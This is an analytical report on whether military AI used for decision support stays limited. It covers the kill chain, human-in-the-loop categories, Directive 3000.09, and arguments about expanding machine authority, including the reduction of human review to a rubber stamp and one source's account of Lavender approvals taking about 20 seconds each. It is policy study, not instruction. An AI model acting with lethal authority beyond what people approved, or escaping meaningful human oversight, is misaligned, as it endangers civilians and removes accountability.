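# Whether military AI limited to support roles stays limited

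## What counts as a support role, and what counts as expansion

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for many kinds of software, from programs that plan maintenance to the controls of weapons that find their own targets. Between these extremes, armed forces adopt tools to save time in the use of force while leaving the decision to a person. These tools sort video, combine reports from many sensors, rank possible targets and draft options for a commander. AI is in a *support role* when it prepares, sorts or recommends in this way and a person decides on the use of force. People disagree about whether AI stays in support roles, partly because they disagree about what counts as leaving one.

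Software that flags vehicles in drone video is one example of a support role. A drone films a road for hours, and a model trained on labelled images marks anything that resembles a truck or a tank. An analyst who once had to watch all the footage now looks mainly at what the model marked. What would have to change before this became a weapon that picks its own targets?

The recognition model could stay as it is, but someone would have to write a rule for which marked vehicles count as targets, connect the output to a weapon, and remove the step where the process waits for a person. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel at which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished decision-making systems, which can link data processing to physical force, from decision-support systems, which need a human to turn their output into action. Neil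 Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the same panel that the targeting rule is a significant addition because detecting the shape of a tank does not settle whether anyone may legally attack that tank at that moment.

### The kill chain

Soldiers call the path from noticing something to striking it the *kill chain*. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The flagging software is part of the first step. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes similar models that search thermal images, radar, phone calls and social-media posts.

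Finding can also mean drawing inferences about people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes software that nominates a person because data on that person's habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. Such a nomination is much harder to check than a mark on a video frame. An analyst can look at the frame and see that the software marked a tractor as a tank, but has no comparably direct way to check a correlation between two people's movements.

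Software can help fix a target (establish its location) and track it (keep that location current). Blanchard and Bruun cite an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", that reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a person they have already chosen arrives at a given place.

In the fourth step, targeting in the narrow sense, someone decides what to strike and with which weapon. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case. Analysts ask a system for targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already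 overhead. The system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every choice, but they choose among options the software has presented.

Engaging means applying force. AI can guide a munition in its last seconds towards a target that a person chose, but the weapon is autonomous only if the AI also chooses the target. In the last step, assessment, software compares images from before and after the strike, estimates the damage and informs the decision whether to strike again.

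According to Blanchard and Bruun, autonomous weapons work only at the stage where a force carries out its mission, while decision-support systems (software that analyses information and offers assessments, ranked targets or courses of action) can be used at nearly every stage. The decision behind a strike may have taken shape long before the strike itself.

A system's position in the chain also affects how many people can catch its errors before they have consequences. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer on the 2023 panel, observed that when software only detects objects in satellite images, its output passes through human decision-makers who can catch mistakes. Far less of that checking remains when software proposes the action itself. Both are support roles, so a general verdict on "decision support" would not fit either one well.

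### In, on and out of the loop

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale of how people and computers can share work. At the lowest level the person does everything. At the next levels the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. Above that it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all, and at the top level it acts without regard to the person.

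For the use of force, the break comes between levels five and six. If the person does nothing, the weapon does not fire at level five but does at level six.

Military writers usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A human *in the loop* must approve each action. A human *on the loop* watches and can stop actions that the machine starts. When the human is *out of the loop*, the machine acts without either check. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to three categories in American policy: semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

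The same equipment can move between categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does so alone. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that what a system is depends on its configuration and orders as well as its design. Evidence that a system can act alone is also only weak evidence that its operators let it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, although its operator still makes the final decision on each target.

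The phrase "human in the loop" rarely specifies which steps involve a human. A person may approve every strike and still have had no part in finding, ranking or discarding potential targets.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Most of the official definitions in this debate come from one document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known by its number, Directive 3000.09. (The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days; the wording here is that of 2023.)

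Under the directive, a weapon counts as an *autonomous weapon system* if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so American policy counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system may still detect and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. In this sense, a system can have a "human in the loop" even if nobody pulls the trigger at the moment of firing, as long as the operator chooses the target.

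Much then depends on what counts as a "specific target group." The directive's examples are particular groups, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks. A type of target does not qualify, so a weapon released against any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon. In a hypothetical case in Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, they are making choices that the original human selection arguably no longer covers.

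The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states explicitly that this standard does not put a human in the loop, though many people read it as a promise that a human will approve each strike. A commander who studies the area, decides that the weapon suits it and launches can satisfy the requirement, even if the weapon then operates autonomously. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. The directive also does not ban anything outright. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development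 of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone or the software that flags vehicles in the drone's video. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it also does not cover programs that generate target recommendations or rank courses of action for a commander. The law of war still governs the resulting strike, but the directive's requirements for realistic testing, trained operators and understandable controls do not apply to the programs used to prepare it.

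Analysts disagree about whether the directive's definition should cover decision-support software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would keep the categories and add rules on human oversight of decision support. *Defining Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further. It argues that software which assigns targets to drones and determines when to strike can "select and engage" in exactly the directive's sense, and that the definition should cover such software. That is persuasive for a program that sends orders to weapons, but less so for one that only marks trucks. Their proposal is inconsistent about the second kind of program. The definition they offer requires an ability to engage without further human intervention, yet they also want to cover any agent whose actions *can lead to* a kill, which might include a program that only marks trucks.

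### Three ways a role can grow

"Expansion" covers at least three different changes, and a system can undergo one without the others.

| Kind of expansion | What changes | Example with the drone-video software |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | The same tool gets more tasks, users or data; people keep the final decision | A second command uses it to flag boats |
| More authority | A decision that a person used to make passes to the machine | A drone strikes a flagged vehicle unless someone objects in time |
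| Thinner review | A person still approves, but with too little time or information to judge independently | An analyst who had ten minutes for each flag now has twenty seconds |

Ukraine's battlefield software Delta is a clear example of wider scope. According to Bondar and Mande, it began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, and gradually added applications for coordinating drone flights, friend-or-foe identification, video with AI analysis and secure messaging. None of those additions alone lets a machine decide to fire. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, by contrast detects and attacks radar emitters on its own, so it has extensive authority but a very narrow scope. Patriot's auto-fire mode has a similar combination.

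Some changes are hard to classify. When a tool that described the battlefield begins to recommend strikes, it has gained a task, which counts as wider scope. But the new task is closer to the decision, and may weaken the analyst's review more than ten new data feeds would. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt. Another, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, is that a system that merges several steps of analysis into a single recommendation leaves the user less to verify.

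It is harder to distinguish thinner review of the machine's work from more authority for the machine. If an analyst approves everything within seconds, the machine is arguably making the decision. Davison warned the 2023 panel about a human reduced to a "rubber stamp" in this way. The distinction still matters because, while approval remains necessary, a commander can restore real review by slowing the work down or adding staff. Once the machine acts by default, somebody has to change its settings or orders first. Klonowska, more fundamentally, doubts that the human's influence can be separated from the machine's at all. She notes that a user with five hours to make a decision works with the software quite differently from a user with one hour. On that view, thinner review is a matter of degree, with no definite starting point.

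Each kind of expansion also leaves different evidence. More authority shows up in control settings and rules of engagement, and wider scope in contracts, user numbers and data connections. Thinner review may leave no written record, because a human still approves every strike, as the rule requires. To detect it, an investigator would need to know how long people spend on each recommendation, how often they reject one, and what they can consult besides the software. Wood and colleagues make the related point that a criticism of military AI that is sound for one type of system often fails for another.

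Scope, authority and review can affect one another, and it is not obvious in advance how. Adding cameras widens the scope and produces more flags, so each flag gets less review unless the force hires analysts at the same rate. A strict limit on the AI's authority can also make review worse, because a person must then sign off on every flag as the number rises.

Directive 3000.09 can require a new senior review when an autonomous weapon's targets or missions change substantially, but no clause in it applies when a video-sorting tool is put to a second use.

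## The case that support roles can stay limited

Directive 3000.09 does little to stop decision-support software from taking on new work, so people who expect such software to stay in a support role mostly argue from incentives. They think armed forces acting in their own interest will keep humans in charge of the use of force, because the machines work better that way and commanders prefer it.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

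The best-developed version of this view is in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar who served as a US Navy intelligence officer. They argue that greater reliance on AI makes people more important in war.

The reasoning starts by dividing a decision into parts, as Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) had already done in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. Data come from the world. Prediction fills in what the data leave out, for instance that a blurred shape is probably a truck. Judgment is deciding how much each possible outcome matters, and action is carrying out the choice. Soldiers call roughly the same cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

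Machine learning has lowered the price of prediction. When a product gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. People use prediction with data and judgment, so demand for both rises. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) gives the example of a weather forecast. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet compared with carrying it. As people get more forecasts, they have more of these judgments to make.

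To reach a conclusion about war, the argument also needs the premise that nobody can make most military judgments in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that where someone can specify beforehand which action should follow each prediction, one judgment can cover many cases and a machine can do the rest. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient. They think war is mostly like diabetes or depression, because people disagree about the aims, reliable data are scarce, and an enemy who learns what the software looks for will start doing something else.

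They sort military tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines can take over: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: a weapon may fire on the wrong people |
| Difficult aims | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

Lindsay also reviews eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks that suit machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback, no reliance on common sense, and no need to explain the result. War does badly on almost all of them. The exception is tolerance for error, since commanders accept some mistakes, though far fewer in a hostage rescue. Another condition is that what the machine has learned should not change quickly. Lindsay points out that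 if AI speeds up war, it will undermine this condition for its own success.

The most bureaucratic tasks, such as supply, personnel, medicine and some intelligence analysis, come closest to full automation. Standard forms and procedures produce the data, and the aims rarely change suddenly. Even in these tasks, Lindsay expects people to keep doing part of the work. After the American strikes on Iran began in 2026, Lindsay restated the position in The Conversation's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, writing that "Commanders still command" even though the language model Claude was helping planners sort information and set target priorities.

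In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay put planning among the tasks that need a person, but they had in mind systems that recognized images, translated text and won at Go. Software now drafts plans. Feffer, in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, cites a US Air Force targeting exercise in which an AI system worked over 100 times faster than people and scored 97 percent for "tactical viability" against their 48 percent. One exercise, reported second-hand by a columnist, is thin evidence, and the score seems to measure whether the plans would work, not whether they served the right aim. Still, results like this make it harder to argue that a lack of common sense will keep machines out of planning.

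The distinction between prediction and judgment may not last either. Johnson (2022) expects it to blur as machines analyse and combine the information people use to make decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system" without formally replacing anyone. For example, someone has to decide what makes one target rank above another on a list, and the officer reading the list may never have considered the question.

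A more basic problem with the argument is that human judgment can become more valuable while people exercise it earlier and less often. Suppose an officer spends a week deciding which vehicles, in which area, count as targets, and drones then strike those vehicles without asking again. The officer's judgment matters enormously, since one mistake recurs in every strike, but the machine has still gained authority. The table has a similar problem. It marks automation with clear aims and poor data as risky, which explains why such automation might go wrong but not why a force would refrain from it. So the argument gives good reason to think that armed forces will keep needing people, but much weaker reason to think that a person will approve each strike.

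### Commanders and control

Officers have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that chooses its targets. It might hit friendly troops or start a fight nobody ordered. Other units cannot plan around it if they do not know what it will do. If it kills the wrong people, investigators will want to know who sent it.

The computer scientist David Parnas acted on such distrust in the 1980s when he resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas objected that nobody could test the system realistically before it had to work in a war, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Ordinary military software became reliable because people repaired it in use, with programmers sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but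 a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

Senior officers today also say they want to keep the decision to strike. According to *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command has confirmed that the command uses AI but humans make the final decisions on strikes. The retired officers in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, a news report from June 2026, mostly agree. General Joseph Votel, who led the same command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI in target selection because the command had never had enough analysts to go through everything it collected. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

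I would not lean too heavily on these statements.

They are declarations of intent, and armed forces have good reason to reassure the public. Deptula's standard is that commanders keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", which is close to the wording of Directive 3000.09 and just as flexible.

Commanders have also accepted weapons they could not control. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, told Task & Purpose that a land mine cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall once in place. Armies laid mines anyway because they knew where the mines were and roughly what they would do. This suggests commanders care most about predictable effects. Human approval is one way to get those, but a sufficiently reliable autonomous weapon would be another, so commanders' reason for requiring human approval should weaken as the weapons improve.

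Whether AI stays in support roles may also depend on who is in command. Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace people in decisions about using force. He gave only a generic example, a sensor that detects movement and a weapon that then fires. If the claim is true, either not all commanders want to keep control or other pressures can outweigh that wish. The United States is not obviously an exception, since *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses fully autonomous weapons already in testing.

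The idea that officers answer for results also has a weak point. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, asks what standard applies to a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI-written recommendation, and finds no answer in published Australian doctrine. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves warn that when many people share a judgment, everyone is responsible and no one is. An officer in that position might feel safer approving the machine's recommendation than overruling it.

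### Person and machine as a team

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued for what he calls "centaur" warfighting. The term comes from chess, where a centaur is a human player and a computer working as a team. For some years after computers began to beat world champions, these teams could still beat computers playing alone. Scharre hopes that armed forces can likewise combine a machine's speed and precision with a person's ability to cope with the unfamiliar. If they can, keeping the person is a military advantage as well as a moral safeguard.

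The advantage depends on the analyst and the software making different mistakes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of software that learned to find tanks from European or winter images and then has to find them in a desert. An analyst who knows where the images came from can treat the software's output with suspicion. Lindsay would count much more than this as teamwork, including deciding what the software should predict and repairing it when it breaks.

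The chess example can also be used against this argument, because chess programs kept improving and a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best of them. A human reviewer might likewise add little or nothing to military software that was right 97 percent of the time.

Suppose the software produces 100 strike plans, of which 97 are sound. A reviewer rejects all three bad plans but also, by mistake, five good ones. The team makes five errors where the software alone would have made three, but if a bad plan means bombing a clinic and a wrongly rejected plan means an hour's delay, the commander should still keep the reviewer. For a ship's crew under missile attack, wrongly rejecting a shot is the worse error, because it may sink the ship. The case for the team is therefore strongest where there is time to wait and a mistaken strike would be terrible.

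It also depends on the reviewer being able to spot bad plans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that operators generally lack tools to warn them when AI is failing, and that image classifiers can be wrong while reporting high confidence. Automation bias makes bad plans even harder to spot. Some US Army writers treat good teamwork between people and machines as something armed forces have yet to work out. The foreword to Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, describes the central challenge as deciding when commanders should trust conclusions that machines helped produce.

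### Ammunition, air plans and other staff work

Much of an armed force's work involves no decision about whom to attack, and some of the largest savings may come from that work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work through two cases.

One support role is getting ammunition to Army artillery. Units report what they have and what they expect to need over the next 72 hours, in reports with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff officers check the figures by voice, email and chat, write an order, and then look for trucks, crews and passable roads. The proposal is to add all this information to the Maven Smart System, the software that the Army already uses for targeting. Maven would keep a draft order up to date, and a commander would review and send it. Even if the Army later let Maven send these orders by itself, that would extend its authority only to shells and trucks. A mistake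 could leave a battery short of ammunition, which is serious, but the change would not let the software choose what the battery fires at.

The other case is scheduling air attacks, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the first flight. Planners choose targets, match them with weapons and aircraft, and arrange crews, refuelling and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the flights, and late changes force further changes throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would give the scheduling to algorithms like those that parcel companies use, which might cut 12 to 18 hours of work to a few. They would leave the choice of weapon and the tactical planning to experienced people. They find the main obstacle is access to data, much of which is in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. That fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that good data become more valuable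 as prediction gets easier.

The overall picture in 2026 also roughly fits this view. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the US military's AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. However, it attributes the slow pace of change to barriers to adoption, some of which the Pentagon is trying to remove.

The ammunition case seems to me the more convincing of the two.

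The air schedule leads to strikes, so if scheduling speeds up, people must approve more targets or approve them faster. Ammunition supply also affects targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want faster resupply because Maven has sped up artillery fire so much that units could run out of shells. Faster resupply would let the guns keep firing at the higher rate, and each target would get less attention unless the number of reviewers also rose.

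Leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgment still needs. Logistics software gives nobody a reason to let software decide whether to strike, but it can contribute to less careful review of that decision. Similar tools may also spread to more aggressive uses. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects armed forces to adopt AI agents for work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

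### What would count for or against this view

If the view is right, armed forces will probably automate most heavily where data are plentiful and aims are settled, and confine weapons that choose their own targets to narrow settings, such as defence against incoming missiles. The view also implies wider use of support tools, so the spread of a tool like Maven to new commands and staff work would not count against it.

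Demand for human judgment should also grow. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to require better-educated personnel and more judgment from junior ranks. They also expect enemies to respond with decoys, poisoned data and disinformation, which would give those people more to do. If a force used AI to multiply its strikes while cutting the staff who review them, that would be evidence against their prediction. Records showing that reviewers almost never reject a recommendation would also be evidence against it, unless the recommendations were almost never wrong.

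Commanders should take authority back from systems that prove unreliable, as they have with some older weapons. They should also be slow to hand it over again.

The most informative cases are those in which a machine could already act alone. If people make the decision only because the software is not yet good enough, their role is little evidence of whether the limit will last. The Altius drone, whose operator still makes the final decision, is better evidence. A force that kept the approval step in the middle of a war, even when it lost targets or lives by waiting for a person, would be better evidence still.

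## The case that they grow, and the case that limits survive only in name

People who expect the machine's role to grow can agree with Goldfarb and Lindsay that human judgment is valuable. They expect it to grow because a person who judges well but slowly holds up everything else, and somebody will eventually want to remove that delay.

### How the reviewer becomes the slowest step

Suppose a force takes 60 minutes from spotting a vehicle to striking it. Identifying it, tracking it and choosing a weapon take 50 minutes, and an officer's review takes the other 10. Halving the review would save only 5 minutes in 60, so a force in a hurry would first look for savings elsewhere. Then software cuts the 50 minutes to 5. The process now takes 15 minutes, the review takes up two-thirds of that, and halving the review would save a third of the total. Doubling the software's speed would save only two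 and a half minutes.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The part of a process that nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole process can get. However good the software becomes, this force can never strike more than six times as fast as it originally did unless someone shortens or removes the review.

The case for expansion adds that a force will try to shorten those ten minutes, in steps that each look much like the last. The ten minutes become five, then the officer starts to approve targets in batches, and later the officer only watches and can object. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, see the beginning of this process in tools that companies present as advisory. In 2023 the software company Palantir demonstrated a system that could recommend particular missile deployments and artillery strikes. Grey and Segerie argue that as commanders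 struggle to keep pace, such tools push them to delegate more.

Perry World House traces a progression from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped crews calculate when to release a bomb, through the laser-guided bombs of Vietnam and the satellite-guided kits of the late 1990s, to software that recognizes targets inside an area an operator has marked out. At each stage the crew had less to do. But the earlier steps are weak evidence about the latest one, because the bombsight took over a calculation and the newest software takes over part of the choice of target.

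### Four mechanisms

Calling this a slippery slope does not explain why anyone would take the next step. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, is about legislation and courts, but much of its analysis also applies here. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case in which one decision, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision, which you oppose. He then distinguishes the ways this can happen.

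A first decision can lead to a second by making it cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. Thirty percent of each pro-camera group thinks cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42 percent and fail, while plain cameras get 56 percent and pass. A few years later the cameras are up and face recognition costs nothing extra, so it passes with 60 percent, against the wishes of the plain-camera voters who helped get the cameras installed.

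A force with a supervised drone has already bought the airframe, sensors, processor and labelled images that an autonomous version would use. Altmann and Sauer (2017) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be just "a checkbox to be clicked on a graphical user interface". That leaves out the cost of testing whether the weapon works autonomously, which may be the largest cost remaining.

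The first decision can also change attitudes. People who have no time to study a question often assume that an existing rule is sound. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when the subject seems to call for experts and when the public trusts the institution that made the rule, and military technology often meets both conditions. How far the precedent extends then depends largely on the reason people see for it. From a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, people could conclude that a machine may fire when no person could react in time, or more broadly that it may fire whenever it is faster than a person. They may also forget the original reason over the years while still remembering the gun.

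Small changes can go unnoticed. Voters and legislators focus on large ones, reporters rarely cover the sixth or seventh step in a series, and anyone who objects to every step looks like an extremist. Directive 3000.09 has a similar weakness. It requires a new senior review only after a substantial change, so a run of minor updates might never trigger one.

The fourth mechanism is political momentum. Legislators cannot measure how strong a movement is, so they judge by whether it has been winning. Volokh distinguishes this from a change in actual political power, which occurs when the first decision gives people a stake in the second. Military spending, for example, creates jobs at contractors, whose employees then press for more spending. In a 2026 paper urging Congress to act, the American advocacy group ARI likewise warns that programs in procurement "acquire constituencies". The Pentagon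 may now be creating such a constituency. Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the memo came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The command would presumably have a budget to defend and officers whose careers depended on autonomy.

None of the four mechanisms depends on a foreign rival. Lower costs and unnoticed changes can operate within a single headquarters. Changed attitudes and momentum usually require a wider audience, but a domestic one, such as Congress or the public, is enough.

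A rival matters more to the slowest-step argument, because the harm from a delay depends on how fast the enemy acts. Commanders can take ten minutes for review if the enemy needs an hour. Yet commanders can also create urgency. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent scarcity of time from induced scarcity. Scarcity is inherent when no order can lengthen the time available, as with a nuclear missile, which typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. It is induced when superiors press their staff to keep up with the software.

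### Those who fear the growth and those who want it

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, expect speed to decide future combat, because a weapon that waits for a signal from its operator loses to one that does not. Software is easy to copy or steal, so they expect other states to follow whichever one goes first. They fear that in a crisis, two swarms of drones might face each other at close range, each programmed to react within a split second to signs of attack, and one might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. They therefore want a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and Sauer argued again in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. However, their 2017 forecast starts from armed drones, and they say little about whether software that sorts video or ranks targets would also lead to autonomous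 weapons.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) expect military leaders who compare people with machines to "inevitably conclude" that the machines should replace human operators, because a country that declines a better system may look irresponsible. As machines take over more of an operation, people find it harder to follow and therefore to oversee. Fujimoto and Benz worry that nobody will detect the loss of control until it is complete, and suggest tracking it with long-term statistical studies. They also suggest that each state might insist its adversaries keep people in charge, even if it does not trust those people.

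The word "inevitably" is too strong. Fujimoto and Benz adapt a general argument about AI displacing people throughout society, and they concede that the idea still has no formal definition in the military case. Without one, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their forecast.

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense in 2016, made a similar prediction on grounds of military need. Altmann and Sauer report him as saying that the race for speed would inexorably lead to machines with lethal authority. He is more guarded in the remarks they quote, where he accepts that growth might become necessary but doesn't say he wants it. Work said the United States would delegate authority only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide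 how to compete. He added that the Pentagon had not fully worked this out.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has given a humanitarian reason for letting machines decide when to fire. A machine feels no fear or stress and has no instinct to save itself, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. On this view, a force should hand over the decision once machines make fewer wrongful attacks than people do, even if no rival or deadline is pressing it to.

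Grey and Segerie reply that a machine would need to apply legal concepts that depend heavily on context, and that programmers have struggled to put even simple rules into code. Other critics reject the comparison of error rates because they think letting an algorithm decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate it is. Arkin's argument seems stronger for telling a tank from a bus than for deciding how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

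The Pentagon's current leaders mostly talk about how fast the military should adopt AI. Hegseth has called for the department to do so at "wartime speed". In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up adoption (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). ARI sees a push across two administrations, based on a judgment that moving slowly is worse than adopting AI before anyone has settled questions of safety and oversight. Faster adoption could still mean more support tools, with people making every decision. The proposed command for autonomous warfare is a more direct sign that the leadership wants machines to do more.

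### Limits that survive only in name

A third group expects the rule to stay in place while its meaning changes. The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that states make norms through practice as well as negotiation. Diplomats may spend years discussing how much human control a weapon needs, while engineers, testers and crews settle the question in particular cases by deciding what an operator sees, how much time the operator has and what counts as doing the job properly. If nobody objects, that arrangement becomes normal, and later weapons need only meet the same standard.

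The American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is especially open to this kind of change, because officers judge what is appropriate partly by what they are used to. Suppose a unit reviews targets for ten minutes each, then five, then one. People compare each new pace with the one before it, so reviews can get shorter without anyone amending the directive.

Diplomats and lawyers have long debated "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea to decision-support systems, even though a person always decides. They argue that the person is there partly to catch the machine's failures, and that a reviewer without the time or information to do so provides only a "procedural façade of control". For approval to be meaningful under their standard, reviewers must be able to check whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered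 view of its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and reject it.

Their main example is Israel's bombing of Gaza after October 2023, as anonymous sources described it to +972 Magazine. One source said that software had raised the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase that no targeting staff could plausibly grow to match. Reviewers said that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and that they had no time to look closely. One source who used Lavender, a system that marks individuals as suspected militants, spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The same reporting put Lavender's error rate at roughly 10 percent, and checking a person's sex would catch very few of those errors.

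The evidence comes from a small number of unnamed people, and it cannot show how typical their experience was. If it is accurate, though, a human approved each target and the review still failed every part of the standard. Grey and Segerie draw a similar conclusion from work by Bode and Tom Watts on weapons whose operators have seconds to verify a target. (How much reviewers actually catch is a separate matter, on which researchers have made measurements.)

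This view and the case for expansion can lead to opposite predictions about whether the formal rule lasts. In the 15-minute process described earlier, removing a ten-minute review would save most of the time. If the review has already shrunk to 20 seconds, removing it saves almost nothing. The commander then has little reason to push for its removal and good reason to keep a signature that satisfies the lawyers. An approval step might therefore last much longer once it involves little actual review. Missile defence is an exception, because even 20 seconds may be too long there.

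Some reforms would therefore fail to address the problem. ARI wants Congress to require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male would meet that requirement. Amoroso and colleagues propose software that deliberately slows people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear assignment of responsibility along the chain of command, and training operators to doubt the machine. All of these measures would slow operations, and the force usually bought the software for speed.

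### Where the chain could break

The slowest-step argument depends on several causal claims, and each could fail.

AI might not save the time its buyers expect. Some people hope AI will detect nuclear launches sooner and give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues point out that even a very accurate system could occasionally report missiles that do not exist. Leaders would have to check the warning, which would take longer if the software gave no explanation, and this could use up all the time gained. In conventional war, the slowest step may be the supply of shells or aircraft, in which case cutting the review saves no time.

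Human review can also be slow either because there are many decisions to make or because each one takes time. A force with a long list of fixed targets can hire more reviewers. Ten reviewers can check ten times as many targets as one, still spending ten minutes on each. Extra reviewers don't help when a missile is 40 seconds away, because even a single decision takes too long. The argument is therefore convincing for missile defence and some fleeting targets, but for prepared lists it holds only if somebody decides not to pay for the extra reviewers.

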